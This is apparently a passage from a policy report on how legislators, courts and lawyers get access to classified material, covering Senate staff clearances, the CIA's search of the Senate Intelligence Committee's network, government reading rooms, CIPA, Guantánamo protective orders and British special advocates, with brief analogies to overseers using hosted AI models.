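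### The dispute over cleared staff

Before 2021, there was a strong case for giving more Senate staff access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). As of April 2019, 637 Senate staff had active clearances, including 284 with access to SCI at the Top Secret level (TS/SCI). Only 37 of the 100 senators had a staff member with TS/SCI access, according to POGO. Most of these staff worked for committees, so a senator who wasn't on the right committee could have to carry out the constitutional duty to vote on a war without an aide who could read the intelligence behind it.

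In September 2019, Murphy offered an amendment to let more senators' personal aides apply for SCI access, then withdrew it. The text in POGO's collection would have allowed one such aide to each senator on the five committees and subcommittees whose members were already allowed a third cleared employee, though Bloomberg Government described the amendment as covering every senator. The executive agency holding the information would still have decided whether an aide needed to know it, and could have refused the request.

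Murphy said Mitch McConnell, then the Senate majority leader, opposed the measure but did not explain why. A Senate aide told Bloomberg Government that the chamber could change its policy at any time by revising its security manual. The executive branch could have refused to clear the additional staff, but the aide thought it would usually follow directions from a committee that controls agency budgets. Money was not much of an obstacle, because the agency that grants a clearance pays for the investigation, and the Congressional Budget Office had scored a similar amendment as having "no budgetary impact," according to POGO's *Senate Should Expand Capacity to Conduct Oversight Over Classified Programs*.

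The rule changed in November 2021, when Chuck Schumer, who had replaced McConnell as majority leader, told Democratic senators that each senator could choose one aide to apply for a TS/SCI clearance. The new rule covered senators who were not on the committees named in Murphy's earlier text.

The House did not do the same. In March 2026, the American Governance Institute (2026) proposed letting each representative choose one personal aide to apply for TS/SCI clearance. Under the current policy, an aide who holds that clearance as a military reservist cannot use it in a representative's personal office. The institute wanted to lift that restriction and give cleared staff better training against foreign spies. Like Murphy, it would have left the final decision on need to know to whoever held the information.

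The main argument against these changes is that each new reader can leak a secret, carelessly or on purpose, and gives foreign spies another person to target. This concern helped shape the limits. In the late 1970s, the CIA director and the House Speaker agreed to change how many personal aides could have clearances, as part of a government-wide effort to reduce the total. The number of cleared executive branch staff later grew instead. About 1.4 million people held Top Secret clearances in October 2019, so clearing one more aide for each of the 100 senators would have increased that number by less than 0.01 percent. The risk of leaks would have risen by a larger proportion, because a senator's aide may see unusually important secrets and has more reason than most clearance holders to talk to reporters. Still, that risk alone does not seem enough to justify a limit that left 63 senators without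 such an aide.

### Leaks and leak investigations

The Congressional Research Service describes how Congress investigates breaches but gives no count of breaches or penalties. The public evidence is mostly individual cases, which cannot show whether congressional staff leak more often than executive officials.

James Wolfe was the Senate Intelligence Committee's security director from 1987 to 2017 and received and managed its classified information, according to the indictment in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. James A. Wolfe* (2018). During a leak investigation, he lied to the FBI about disclosing information to a reporter. A judge sentenced him to two months in prison for the false statement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former U.S. Senate Employee Sentenced to Prison Term on False Statements Charge*. He was not convicted of leaking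 classified information. Still, the case is a reminder that the people who run the controls need oversight too, and limits on senators' personal aides would not have applied to him.

A larger episode shows how far leak investigations can intrude on the overseer. Between 2017 and 2020, the Justice Department ran four criminal investigations into leaks of classified information and obtained records of members of Congress, their staff and reporters. *A Review of the Department of Justice's Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024), by the department's Office of the Inspector General, examines this episode.

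Justice Department prosecutors sought "non-content" communications records for 43 congressional staffers. Such records can show whom a person contacted and when, but not what they said. The staffers had all received access to secrets through their oversight work close to the time those secrets appeared in the press. The inspector general concluded that dozens had come under suspicion for "nothing more than performing constitutionally authorized oversight," according to MPR News' *Trump-era Justice Department subpoenaed congressional staffers, watchdog finds* (2024).

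Of the 43 staffers, 21 held Democratic positions, 20 Republican and two nonpartisan, according to The Intercept (2024). The inspector general found no evidence that the career prosecutors were retaliating or choosing people by party. The split also suggests that staff from both parties had access to important secrets, whatever power committee chairs have over clearances.

Many of the targets could not have found out at the time because the department obtained 40 nondisclosure orders for its demands for congressional records. It renewed most of them at least once, and some lasted up to four years, according to The Hill's *Trump DOJ improperly subpoenaed lawmakers, staff during leak investigations*. All four investigations ended without charges against anyone for unauthorized disclosure, according to the inspector general, as quoted by the conservative outlet The Federalist (2024). Leaks are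 hard to prove, so the lack of charges does not clear Congress, but it gives little support to the claim that congressional staff were the source.

In a passage quoted by ABA Journal, the inspector general warned that demanding staff members' records solely because they had access at the relevant time could look like executive interference in legitimate oversight. Agencies need to know who received a secret to trace a leak, but the same list gives prosecutors at the department under scrutiny a set of suspects. An aide who knows this may not open a sensitive file unless he has to. A log of who used a restricted AI model could discourage use in the same way.

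### Delays

Congressional staff can wait a year or more for a clearance decision, according to AGI, but no public data shows how common such waits are. In 2019 a House committee asked the Sergeant at Arms for an unclassified report on average and median times. He produced one but marked it as Controlled Unclassified Information, a category for sensitive but unclassified material. The marking limited the report's release, so outsiders could not use figures that could have helped show how common long waits are.

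According to executive branch data in the research service's 2023 report, the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases took an average of 172 days in fiscal year 2019, against a goal of 114. This is only a rough comparison, because the figure does not separate out congressional staff. More recent data may not help much, since GAO's 2025 High-Risk Report noted that the intelligence director's office lacked sufficiently reliable data on clearance times.

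Clearance delays hurt Congress more than they hurt most agencies. An executive agency can sometimes give a new employee temporary access while the investigation continues, but congressional staff cannot get an interim clearance. Representatives also serve two-year terms, so if a new member requested a clearance for an aide on her first day and the decision took a year, half her term would be over before the aide could read classified material.

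## Review rooms run by the body under review

An agency that does not want to send its secrets to the legislature may instead offer a review room that it runs itself. The largest American example is the room where Senate committee staff studied the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. They read more than six million pages there and wrote a highly critical report. Meanwhile, the CIA removed documents it had already supplied, searched the committee's side of the network and suggested to the Justice Department that the staff might have committed a crime. A developer that hosted a committee's AI account could do much the same.

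### How the CIA came to host the committee

In December 2007 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some of its first interrogations. The agency's director told the Senate Intelligence Committee that cables described the sessions well enough, and he let the committee read them. Two aides spent many months of nights and weekends reading them at the CIA. They found treatment far harsher than the agency had described, according to Dianne Feinstein's *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (2014), a Senate floor speech she gave as the committee's chair. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to review the CIA's whole detention and interrogation program.

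The committee wanted the records in its own offices, as in earlier investigations. CIA Director Leon Panetta offered access in a secure CIA building in northern Virginia instead. The committee had told the CIA it would subpoena unredacted records, including people's true names and the locations of secret prisons, which agencies usually black out. The CIA supplied them, with conditions, to avoid a long court fight, according to its *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014).

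The CIA set up a network called RDINet in June 2009 and owned all the equipment. Senate staff could use the network only inside the building. Before the staff saw a document, outside contractors read it several times, looking for unrelated material and for internal communications that the president might withhold from Congress under executive privilege. The CIA then put the approved documents in a database that the staff could open. The committee's majority and minority staff each had a shared drive for their own notes and drafts. Before staff took a document back to the Capitol, CIA reviewers were supposed to check it and remove the names of junior personnel and of countries where the CIA had held detainees.

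Two signed letters limited what the CIA could do with the committee's side of the network. On June 2, 2009, Feinstein and the committee's vice chairman, Kit Bond, wrote that only the CIA's information technology staff could have access, and that those technicians could not copy information from the system or share it with colleagues unless the committee agreed. Panetta replied two days later. The accountability board that the CIA convened in 2014 quoted his statement that other CIA staff needed to use the network to load and redact documents. In a list of objections to the board's report, Feinstein quoted another passage, in which Panetta agreed that only technicians would have access to the committee's "walled-off network share-drive." The passages are compatible because the first is about the whole network and the second is about the committee's drive.

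The letters did not set out what the CIA should do if it suspected that the committee had a document it was not supposed to have. Panetta wrote only that the two sides' staffs could resolve any remaining security concerns. A longer memorandum covered more details, but investigators found only an unsigned copy.

The separation was also weaker in practice than on paper. The committee had asked for a stand-alone system, but the board found that the CIA had used a common database instead because it made sharing documents easier. Software permissions determined who could open each file, and CIA technicians could see the entire network. The agency monitored the network for security, as it did its other systems. Whenever Senate staff logged in, they had to click past a warning that the CIA might monitor their use and that they had "no expectation of privacy." Feinstein objected that the CIA had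 acknowledged during months of negotiations that it would not monitor the committee's computers, and that a login notice could not change the agreement. The board thought the staff might not have known how much the monitoring captured.

### The documents that disappeared

The documents arrived without an index. Feinstein put the total at 6.2 million pages in March 2014 and more than 6.3 million that December (Congressional Record, 2014). The staff asked the CIA for a search tool, and when they found an important document, they often printed it or saved a copy on their own drive.

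In May 2010, Senate Intelligence Committee staff noticed that some documents were gone. CIA personnel at the site first denied removing anything, then blamed technology contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal. The White House denied it. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, eventually learned that the CIA had removed about 870 documents or pages in February and another 50 or so in May.

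The accountability board counted 926 removed documents, close to Feinstein's figures, but dated the removals to May. It said the CIA had mistakenly mixed them in with the others before anyone had checked them for executive privilege. A committee aide objected that the CIA should not take back a document on its own once it had supplied it, even by mistake. After the White House reviewed the documents, the CIA returned most of them and withheld those it considered privileged. A CIA official apologized to the committee on May 17. According to Feinstein, the White House counsel and the CIA promised not to remove documents or enter the committee's network without authorization again.

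The removed documents were a tiny fraction of the millions in the database, but the staff apparently took about three months to discover the first removal and could not have known in advance which documents they would need. If the Senate had held the records, the CIA would have had to ask for them back.

The board cited the removals as evidence that the committee knew the CIA did not regard the committee's side of the network as off-limits. This argument is weak, because the board also reported that the White House had agreed that such removals should stop. The board's better evidence was that CIA staff had sometimes searched for documents on the committee's side with little controversy. In January 2011, for instance, a committee aide asked the CIA to look for documents he thought were missing. White House lawyers also asked the agency to check whether the committee already had a document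 before claiming privilege over it. Feinstein replied that letting the CIA look for documents at the committee's request did not permit it to search whenever it wanted.

### The Panetta review

While the CIA was supplying records, some of its employees were drafting summaries of them for Panetta, which became known as the Panetta review. The committee's staff found some of these drafts in 2010 using the CIA's search tool. According to Feinstein, the employees had acknowledged significant wrongdoing by the agency in the drafts and agreed with much of what the staff had concluded from the same records. She said most of the drafts later disappeared from the database too, probably in 2010.

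The CIA considered the review a privileged internal document that it had never agreed to provide. It also said the committee's request covered only records up to January 22, 2009, before the review was written. Feinstein denied that the committee had ever accepted a cutoff date and said the Senate's lawyers did not recognize the privilege for documents the executive branch gave Congress for oversight. In 2015 a federal judge let the CIA withhold the review from a journalist under the Freedom of Information Act, as the Department of Justice summarizes in *Leopold v. CIA* (2015). That ruling concerned public access, so it did not settle whether the committee could keep its copy.

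Senate staff most likely got the drafts through a mistake by the CIA. The search tool did not enforce the network's access limits, so it could return files that the staff were not supposed to see. According to the inspector general's findings quoted in Techdirt's *The Faulty Google Search That Set Off A Constitutional Crisis*, the faulty settings dated from November 2009 and the CIA corrected them only in April 2013. The fault also affected the committee's own files. On November 1, 2012, months before the fix, a Senate aide told the CIA that the tool was indexing the majority staff's work and asked the agency to stop it, according to emptywheel's *How CIA Criminalized a Senate Staffer Google Search*, which draws on Katherine Hawkins's analysis of the inspector general's report.

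A CIA security team instead concluded that someone had gone directly to the folder containing the drafts and copied them, and that one Senate employee had opened at least 166 files. It did not establish how that person had found the folder. Feinstein said the inspector general had examined and rejected the claim of direct copying. She did not claim to know whether the CIA had provided the drafts on purpose, by accident or through a whistleblower.

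The review became much more important in June 2013, when the CIA officially responded to the committee's study and disputed findings that, according to Feinstein, it had accepted in its own drafts. The staff then took a printed portion of the review to a safe in a Senate office building. They blacked out names and locations themselves, without first giving the pages to the CIA's reviewers. Feinstein said this was lawful and in keeping with the spirit of the agreement, and that the committee feared the CIA would make the drafts disappear again. That fear was reasonable given what had happened in 2010, but the staff still skipped a check that the committee had accepted.

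### The search of the committee's drive

In late 2013 Feinstein asked the CIA for a complete copy of the Panetta review. A CIA lawyer suspected the committee already had part of it, partly because an aide had mentioned seeing "the real response." The lawyer also thought the committee's draft report used language similar to the review's, though Feinstein later said the study did not draw on the review. On January 8, 2014, the CIA refused her request.

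The next day, on the lawyer's instructions, a CIA technician searched the database of documents that the agency had approved for the committee and did not find the drafts. The technician then used an administrator's access to search the whole network, and found copies on the majority staff's drives. Technicians later took screenshots of the folder. The lawyer also asked the CIA's monitoring team to check whether Senate staff had opened or printed the drafts, using its existing records of network activity. He told the team to look only at that folder and warned that this was not "a fishing expedition."

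John Brennan, by then the CIA director, ordered the work to stop on the evening of January 14. The next day he told Feinstein and the committee's vice chairman, Saxby Chambliss, about the search and proposed a joint investigation, which the committee declined. Despite the order, the CIA's Office of Security continued on its own, running a keyword search of all the majority staff's emails on the network and reading some of them. The accountability board said the head of that office thought Brennan's order applied only to the joint investigation.

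On February 7, the CIA's acting general counsel told the Justice Department that Senate staff might have broken a computer crime law. Feinstein pointed out that he had been the chief lawyer for the unit that ran the interrogation program, and that her committee's study mentioned him more than 1,600 times. She saw the referral as a possible attempt to intimidate the staff. Agencies have a duty to report suspected crimes, but he had a personal interest in the committee's investigation.

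### Two official verdicts

The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) found that two lawyers and three technicians had improperly accessed the majority staff's drives or caused others to do so. It accepted that there was no signed memorandum on access, but concluded that the 2009 letters had created a "common understanding" that only technicians would enter the drives, and only to keep the network running.

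The inspector general also found no factual basis for the accusation against the Senate staff, because the acting general counsel had relied on inaccurate information. The office's shorter *Summary of Report* (2014) added that the three technicians were not candid in their interviews. The Justice Department declined to pursue either side. Brennan had defended the search for months but changed his position after the inspector general's findings, according to PBS's *Senate demands public accounting from John Brennan over CIA spying* (2014).

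Brennan then asked the accountability board to decide whether to discipline the five employees. Evan Bayh, a former senator who had served on the Intelligence Committee, chaired the board. The other members were three senior CIA officers and Bob Bauer, who had been White House counsel when Feinstein complained about the missing documents in 2010. The board recommended no discipline. It found that the CIA and the committee had never agreed on how to handle a suspected security breach, and that the employees had acted reasonably in trying to confirm one before accusing the Senate.

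| Question | Inspector general | Accountability board |
|---|---|---|
| Did the 2009 letters limit searches of the committee's drives? | Yes, to technical administration | They did not rule out a search for CIA documents |
| Was the January search improper? | Yes | No, it was reasonable |
| Was it wrong to read staff emails? | The review went ahead after Brennan's order to stop | Yes, but it was a mistake made without bad faith |
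| Did the technicians lack candor? | Yes | The evidence did not support this |

The letters support the inspector general's position on access. The technicians were allowed on the network, but they searched the drives on behalf of the CIA's lawyers and gave them the results. Feinstein and Bond's letter had barred the technicians from sharing information in this way. The board was right that no procedure existed for a suspected breach. But Panetta had written that the two staffs could resolve security concerns between them, so the obvious first step was to ask the committee how it had obtained the drafts, and the CIA did not ask.

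The board thought that a false accusation would have embarrassed the CIA and damaged its relationship with the Senate. But asking a question would not have required an accusation. According to emptywheel's account of Hawkins' analysis, the lawyer's memo gave another reason for not telling the committee: to gather evidence for a possible prosecution before the staff could "get their stories straight."

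The board also counted only five emails that the CIA had improperly reviewed, none of which discussed anything substantive. Feinstein answered that the CIA had run its keyword search on all of the majority staff's emails. Both accounts can be true, and an agency can learn from a keyword search whether its overseer is interested in a particular person or document, even if it opens very few messages.

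The board had no mandate to judge the Office of Security employees who ordered and carried out the email search. Bayh called access to the emails "clearly inappropriate" in a statement published by the CIA (2015), but he attributed it to a mistake by people other than the five under review. In the *Wyden Statement on CIA Accountability Board Report on Agency's Secret Search*, Senator Ron Wyden complained that nobody at the agency had been held accountable. The CIA did accept the board's advice to have a signed agreement on security procedures for any future network it shared with another branch.

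### What the committee gained and lost

For years, the room let the committee's staff search the CIA's cables, emails and internal memos with the names unredacted. The full study runs to more than 6,700 pages, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The committee published its findings and an executive summary in December 2014, and the rest remained classified. A subpoena might have brought the records to the Senate instead, but the CIA was prepared to fight it, and nobody can know how long that would have taken or who would have won.

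The room also helped limit the number of copies in circulation. In late 2009, the CIA's monitoring detected improper activity by one member of the review team, who was later removed. The accountability board called the person a Senate staffer, but Feinstein said it was an employee of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on loan to the committee. Either way, the CIA had a legitimate reason to watch for security breaches, but its monitoring was a problem because it also recorded what the Senate staff did while investigating the CIA.

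The committee reached harsh conclusions despite the CIA's control. It approved its study in December 2012, more than a year before the search of its drives, so the search cannot have influenced the original version. The search came while the staff were revising the study for publication, and the accusation exposed them to a possible criminal investigation. Before the search, the staff had faced the more mundane problems of slow and expensive checks by contractors, a defective search tool, and a database from which documents could disappear.

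The committee also could not interview CIA employees for its study, because many faced a possible criminal investigation by the Justice Department. It used earlier interviews and testimony instead. The CIA's control of the review room did not cause this limitation, and moving the records to the Senate would not have made the interviews possible.

### Reading rooms for the transatlantic trade talks

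From 2013 the European Union and the United States negotiated a trade agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP). The most sensitive texts combined both sides' proposals, so readers could see where each side was refusing to concede. For a long time few legislators could read them. After protests, the German economics ministry opened a reading room for members of the national parliament in early 2016, and members of the European Parliament also got access to the combined texts.

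Visitors to the German room had to leave their phones outside and could stay for up to two hours at a time. They could take handwritten notes, but they could not copy out passages or bring aides or outside experts. The texts were in technical English. A member who did not understand a clause on food standards therefore had to work out its meaning alone, and could not later show the exact wording to a specialist.

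Members could use what they learned to decide how to vote or what to ask the government, but the rules also barred them from disclosing the contents of the texts to voters. Katja Kipping, a leader of Germany's opposition Left party, was not allowed to describe what she had read during her visit, so she wrote about what she had not found. Her readers could learn that the texts had not changed her mind about TTIP, but they could not check whether she was right.

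In May 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of leaked negotiating texts. The leak showed that restrictions on readers cannot protect a document from everyone else who handles it. Greenpeace did not identify its source, so the leak is not evidence that a legislator broke the rules. The German room let legislators see texts that they would not otherwise have seen, but its terms made independent analysis and public debate very difficult.

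### The Epstein files

In November 2025 Congress passed a law requiring the US Justice Department to publish its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. The department published millions of pages with parts blacked out, and lawmakers complained that it had hidden more than the law allowed. In February 2026 the department let members of Congress read unredacted versions on its own computers in one of its offices. Members could take handwritten notes but could not bring staff or electronic devices.

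Representatives Thomas Massie and Ro Khanna, who had led the effort to pass the law, said after a visit to the room that the department had concealed some men's names without good reason. The department soon removed some of those redactions. In this respect the room worked better than the TTIP one, because members could publicly challenge a particular redaction and get the department to change it.

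Days after the room opened, Attorney General Pam Bondi testified before the House Judiciary Committee. Photographs showed that she had brought a page labeled as Representative Pramila Jayapal's "search history," which listed documents from the files. Jayapal, a Democrat on the committee, accused the department of spying on members. The department confirmed that it recorded all searches on its system and said it did so to protect against the release of victims' information.

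That is a good reason to keep a log, but it does not explain why the attorney general needed a list of one member's searches at a hearing where that member would question her. A witness with such a list can anticipate a lawmaker's questions and prepare answers. The photographs do not show whether Bondi used it that way.

The department gained this advantage by running the computers, and did not have to alter a file or block a search. Jayapal found out because a photographer captured the page, and Feinstein found out about the CIA's search because Brennan told her. Neither could see for herself what the host was doing with the records of her work.

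## Classified evidence in court

When the CIA and the Senate Intelligence Committee disagreed about the rules of their review room, they had no neutral party to settle the dispute. In a court case, a judge can do that. American judges can give a party's lawyers access to classified documents, and in a criminal case they can dismiss the charges if the government won't let the defendant use evidence he needs. They have much less control over which lawyers are eligible. The executive branch grants clearances, and it has recently told courts that it can revoke a lawyer's clearance for any reason, without judicial review.

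### A criminal case, step by step

Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to prevent two problems. Prosecutors might withhold secret evidence that would help a defendant, who has a constitutional right to it. A defendant might also threaten to reveal loosely related secrets at trial to make the government drop the case, a tactic called "graymail." The procedure below follows the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024). Courts have generally agreed that the Act sets out a procedure and gives the government no new privilege to keep secrets, according to a longer report from the same service.

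Suppose prosecutors charge an intelligence analyst with giving a reporter a secret assessment of a foreign missile. She says that her supervisor told her to brief the reporter and that a classified email proves it. The email also names the informant who supplied the missile data.

The U.S. Congress requires judges to issue a protective order whenever the government asks for one. The order covers the classified material that prosecutors give the defense, and it usually limits access to people with clearances. The Department of Justice's *2054. Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* tells prosecutors that the order must also provide for secure facilities.

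The analyst's lawyers will therefore generally need clearances to participate fully in the case. When defense lawyers have failed to get them, courts have appointed other lawyers who already had them. Defendants usually don't need a clearance, but some judges have required one because they considered the material so sensitive. A defendant who could not get one could not see the evidence, and her own lawyers could not tell her what it contained.

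Before handing over documents, the government can ask the judge to let it delete passages, substitute a summary or admit the facts the documents would prove. It may make this request in writing to the judge alone. The analyst's lawyers might then receive a version of the email without knowing what prosecutors had removed, and the judge would have to work out what could help the defense without hearing its objections. The court keeps the request under seal so that an appeals court can review the decision later. Some lawmakers have proposed requiring the attorney general to formally claim a privilege before prosecutors can limit a defendant's access this way.

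The defense must also give notice if it expects to reveal classified information. The analyst's lawyers must describe the information to the court and the government specifically enough that prosecutors are not surprised, and a judge can exclude evidence they describe too vaguely. The notice requirement prevents graymail by surprise, but it also gives prosecutors an early look at the defense. To partly offset that advantage, the Act generally requires prosecutors to disclose the evidence they plan to use in reply if the judge admits the defense's material.

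The government can then ask for a hearing on what the defense may use at trial. If the attorney general certifies that a public hearing could expose secrets, the judge must close it to the public. Unlike the private request to delete passages, this hearing includes the defense, which is entitled to enough detail to prepare. The judge rules on each item in writing.

If the judge decides that the email is admissible, the government can offer a substitute, such as a statement that the analyst's supervisor told her to brief the reporter. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the analyst "substantially the same ability" to defend herself as the email would. This one probably would, because her defense does not depend on the informant's name. A statement that she and her supervisor had discussed contacts with the press would not, because it leaves out the supervisor's instruction.

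If the judge rejects the substitute, the attorney general can still object to disclosure in a sworn statement. The judge must then forbid the analyst from revealing the email and dismiss the indictment, unless a smaller penalty would better serve justice. For example, the judge could dismiss one charge or treat it as established that the supervisor gave the instruction. The government can also immediately appeal an order to disclose or a penalty for refusing (U.S. Congress, 1980). If the trial has already begun, it pauses, and the appeals court must hear the appeal within four days and decide it within another four.

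The Act lets the government keep its secret if it accepts losing some or all of its case. The CIA faced no comparable loss when it removed documents from the Senate committee's database.

The threat of dismissal only puts pressure on the executive branch if it wants a conviction. In 1989 an independent counsel, Lawrence Walsh, was prosecuting Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief, for allegedly lying to investigators in the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly supported rebels in Nicaragua. The judge found that Fernandez needed classified information about CIA activities in Central America for his defense. The attorney general refused to allow disclosure, so the judge dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1990. The dismissal was fair to Fernandez, but it meant the executive branch had ended the prosecution of one of its own officials by refusing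 disclosure. A penalty designed to protect defendants can therefore be of little use to an overseer who wants to hold the government to account.

In *United States v. Abu Ali* (2008), an appeals court held that a trial judge had violated a defendant's rights by letting jurors read documents in full when the defendant had seen only censored versions. The court upheld the conviction anyway because it thought the error was harmless. Lawmakers have proposed an explicit ban on showing jurors classified evidence that the defendant has not received.

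### The security officer and the judge

In a criminal case that may involve classified information, the court appoints a Classified Information Security Officer from the Justice Department's Litigation Security Group. The officer helps lawyers and court staff obtain clearances and handle documents correctly. In the analyst's case, the officer would arrange a secure place where her lawyers could read the email and write about it. The group belongs to the department's management division and is separate from the prosecutors, but its staff work for the department that is prosecuting her. The government may also gather information about the trustworthiness of people working for the defense and take it to the judge.

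According to the Congressional Research Service, judges need no clearance, for the same constitutional reasons as members of Congress. An agency therefore can't remove a judge from a case by objecting to the judge's finances or foreign relatives. Jurors don't need clearance either, and the Act's security procedures don't require the government to investigate them.

Judges do not need security clearances, but their law clerks do. A judge who wanted help with a classified report on missile guidance could not simply show it to an engineer she knew. She could read anything the government gave her, but she might have only the government's experts to explain it.

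### The lawyers for Guantánamo prisoners

In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that prisoners at the US naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, could ask federal courts to review their detention through habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), it held that they had a constitutional right to do so. The government often relied on classified intelligence to justify holding them. The Classified Information Procedures Act applies only to criminal prosecutions, so judges in Washington wrote their own protective orders for these cases.

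The main order, which Judge Thomas Hogan issued in September 2008, required the prisoners' lawyers to have clearances. The lawyers had to read, write and store classified material in a secure facility the government provided near Washington. The order presumed that a cleared lawyer needed to know the information in his own client's case and in related Guantánamo cases, so lawyers could compare what the government had said about different prisoners. But they could not tell a client about classified evidence against him unless he had been its source.

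The order also covered the lawyers' own notes. The lawyers had to treat everything a prisoner told them as classified until a "privilege team" had reviewed it. This team consisted of government lawyers and intelligence or law enforcement staff who had not worked on the prisoner's case. They could not pass what they read to the government's lawyers in the case, except for warnings about future violence. The CIA's review room had relied on looser promises and shared software, whereas the Guantánamo order assigned output review to people with no part in the litigation, and a judge could punish them for breaking the rules.

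In November 2008 Judge Richard Leon ordered the release of five of the six men in the *Boumediene* case. The government claimed that the men had planned to travel to Afghanistan to fight American forces, but for those five it relied on a classified document that quoted one unnamed source. Leon found that he had too little information to judge whether the source was reliable. The men could not attend the closed hearings, but their cleared lawyers could, and they challenged the document there. Secrecy did not prevent an effective challenge here, although a prisoner might have noticed a false detail that his lawyers missed.

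A clearance did not give the lawyers an automatic right to every file. In *Al Odah v. United States* (2009), the appeals court in Washington required a judge, before ordering disclosure, to find that the classified information was relevant and helpful to the prisoner's case and that his lawyers needed access to it. The judge also had to consider whether a summary or another substitute would be enough.

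The evidence on leaks is limited but mildly reassuring. In 2009 officials found that defense lawyers in the separate military trials at Guantánamo had obtained information about CIA personnel that the government had not given them. An investigation concluded that the defense team had broken no law. It traced part of the information through a journalist to a former CIA officer, John Kiriakou, who later pleaded guilty to revealing a covert officer's identity.

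In 2012 the government tried to replace the order for prisoners who had no active court case. Their lawyers would have had to sign a new agreement giving the base commander final authority over visits. Defense Department lawyers would have decided whether the prisoners' lawyers needed to know classified material, including material the prisoners' lawyers had written themselves. Judge Royce Lamberth rejected the change, holding that the existing order still applied and that the executive could not control access to a court that was supposed to check it.

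### Al-Haramain, where a clearance was not enough

In a civil suit, the government has a stronger way to protect its secrets, the state secrets privilege. This rule, made by judges, lets the government withhold evidence when disclosure would create a reasonable danger to national security. If the claim succeeds, the court excludes the evidence, however much the other party needs it. By May 2009, both the Bush and Obama administrations had claimed the privilege in lawsuits over electronic surveillance, according to a Congressional Research Service report (2009).

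The Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity with an office in Oregon, brought one of those suits in 2006 with two of its lawyers. Two years earlier, the Treasury Department was investigating the charity and accidentally gave its lawyers a top secret document. The lawyers believed it showed that the government had listened to calls between them and the charity without a warrant. The FBI collected the copies before the suit began. An appeals court ruled that the privilege covered the document and that the plaintiffs could not describe it from memory either.

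The case returned to a trial judge, Vaughn Walker, who decided that a 1978 surveillance law took precedence over the privilege. In January 2009 he ordered the government to process clearances so that members of the charity's legal team could read the document. The government completed the background checks and found lawyers on the team suitable for Top Secret and SCI access. It still refused to show them anything, because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had decided that they did not need to know.

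Walker thought the charity's lawyers plainly needed to see the document, since they could not argue about something they could not read. The government replied that the decision belonged to the executive branch, and that it might withdraw the document from the court if he tried to disclose it. The agency accused of illegal surveillance was therefore deciding whether its accusers needed the evidence. Walker threatened to penalize the government, but eventually let the charity argue its case from public information instead.

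The charity won that way in 2010, and Walker awarded the two lawyers $20,400 each in damages. In 2012 an appeals court reversed the decision because Congress had not clearly allowed such damages claims against the government. The court did not settle who should have the final word on need to know.

An agency might likewise clear a court's expert to use a restricted AI model and then refuse to let her run the one test that mattered. The Guantánamo order reduced a similar risk for lawyers by presuming that a cleared lawyer needed the material in his client's case, which left the government to object if it disagreed.

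### British special advocates

In Britain, by contrast, the person affected is not allowed to see the secret evidence but gets a second lawyer who can see it. Parliament created these "special advocates" for immigration cases in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996) that a man Britain wanted to deport on security grounds had no adequate way to challenge the secret case against him.

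A special advocate is a security-cleared barrister appointed by the government's law officers. Before reading the secret evidence, the advocate can talk freely with the excluded person and his ordinary lawyers. Afterward, he can receive written messages from them but generally needs the court's permission to send anything beyond an acknowledgment. The government learns of any such request and can object. The advocate can question witnesses in the closed hearing and argue that the government should disclose more, but the excluded person is not his client in the ordinary sense and cannot give him instructions about the secret evidence.

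Suppose a man is accused, in secret evidence, of meeting a terrorist recruiter in Leeds on May 4. He was in a Glasgow hospital that day, but he does not know that the date matters. The special advocate knows the date but cannot ask him where he was. A good advocate can point out that the informant has lied before, but may never find the hospital record. In 2011 dozens of special advocates told the government that closed procedures were inherently unfair, even with their help. They had some professional interest in how the system treated them, but almost no one else outside the government and the courts had seen how it worked.

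Courts have partly answered the objection by requiring the government to tell the person the "gist" of the case against him. In *A v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European court held that people detained as suspected terrorists had to know enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions. Britain's highest court applied the same rule a few months later in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. AF*, a case about control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet. In the Leeds example, the government might have to disclose the alleged meeting and its approximate date, but not the informant's name.

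The government's main defense is that the alternatives can be worse for everyone. If a court excludes the secret evidence, the judge has to decide without relevant facts, and the government may lose a case it should have won. In 2010, partly to avoid disclosing intelligence, British ministers settled claims by former Guantánamo prisoners who accused British agencies of complicity in their mistreatment. Parliament extended closed procedures to ordinary civil cases in 2013. Ministers also argued that in some cases even the gist of the evidence would reveal an informant, for example because only one person could have known about a meeting.

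Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges in *AF*, thought the European court was wrong and joined the ruling only because Britain was bound to follow that court's decision. The government later revoked AF's control order rather than disclose more. As under the American Act, it could keep its evidence secret if it gave up the action it wanted to take.

The gist requirement has exceptions. Kashif Tariq, a Home Office immigration officer, lost his security clearance after police arrested two of his relatives in a terrorism investigation, and he sued for race and religious discrimination. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that the employment tribunal could hear secret evidence without telling him its gist. The court saw less need for disclosure when a job was at stake than when a person's liberty was. Tariq could still have a judge examine the reasons for withdrawing his clearance, which American employees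 with similar complaints generally cannot do.

### What *Egan* decided

Thomas Egan was a laborer at a naval base in Bremerton, Washington, that serviced Trident submarines. The Navy let him respond and submit favorable information about himself, but denied him a clearance because of his criminal record. He then lost his job and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears disputes over the firing of federal employees. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (Blackmun, 1988), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the board could review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

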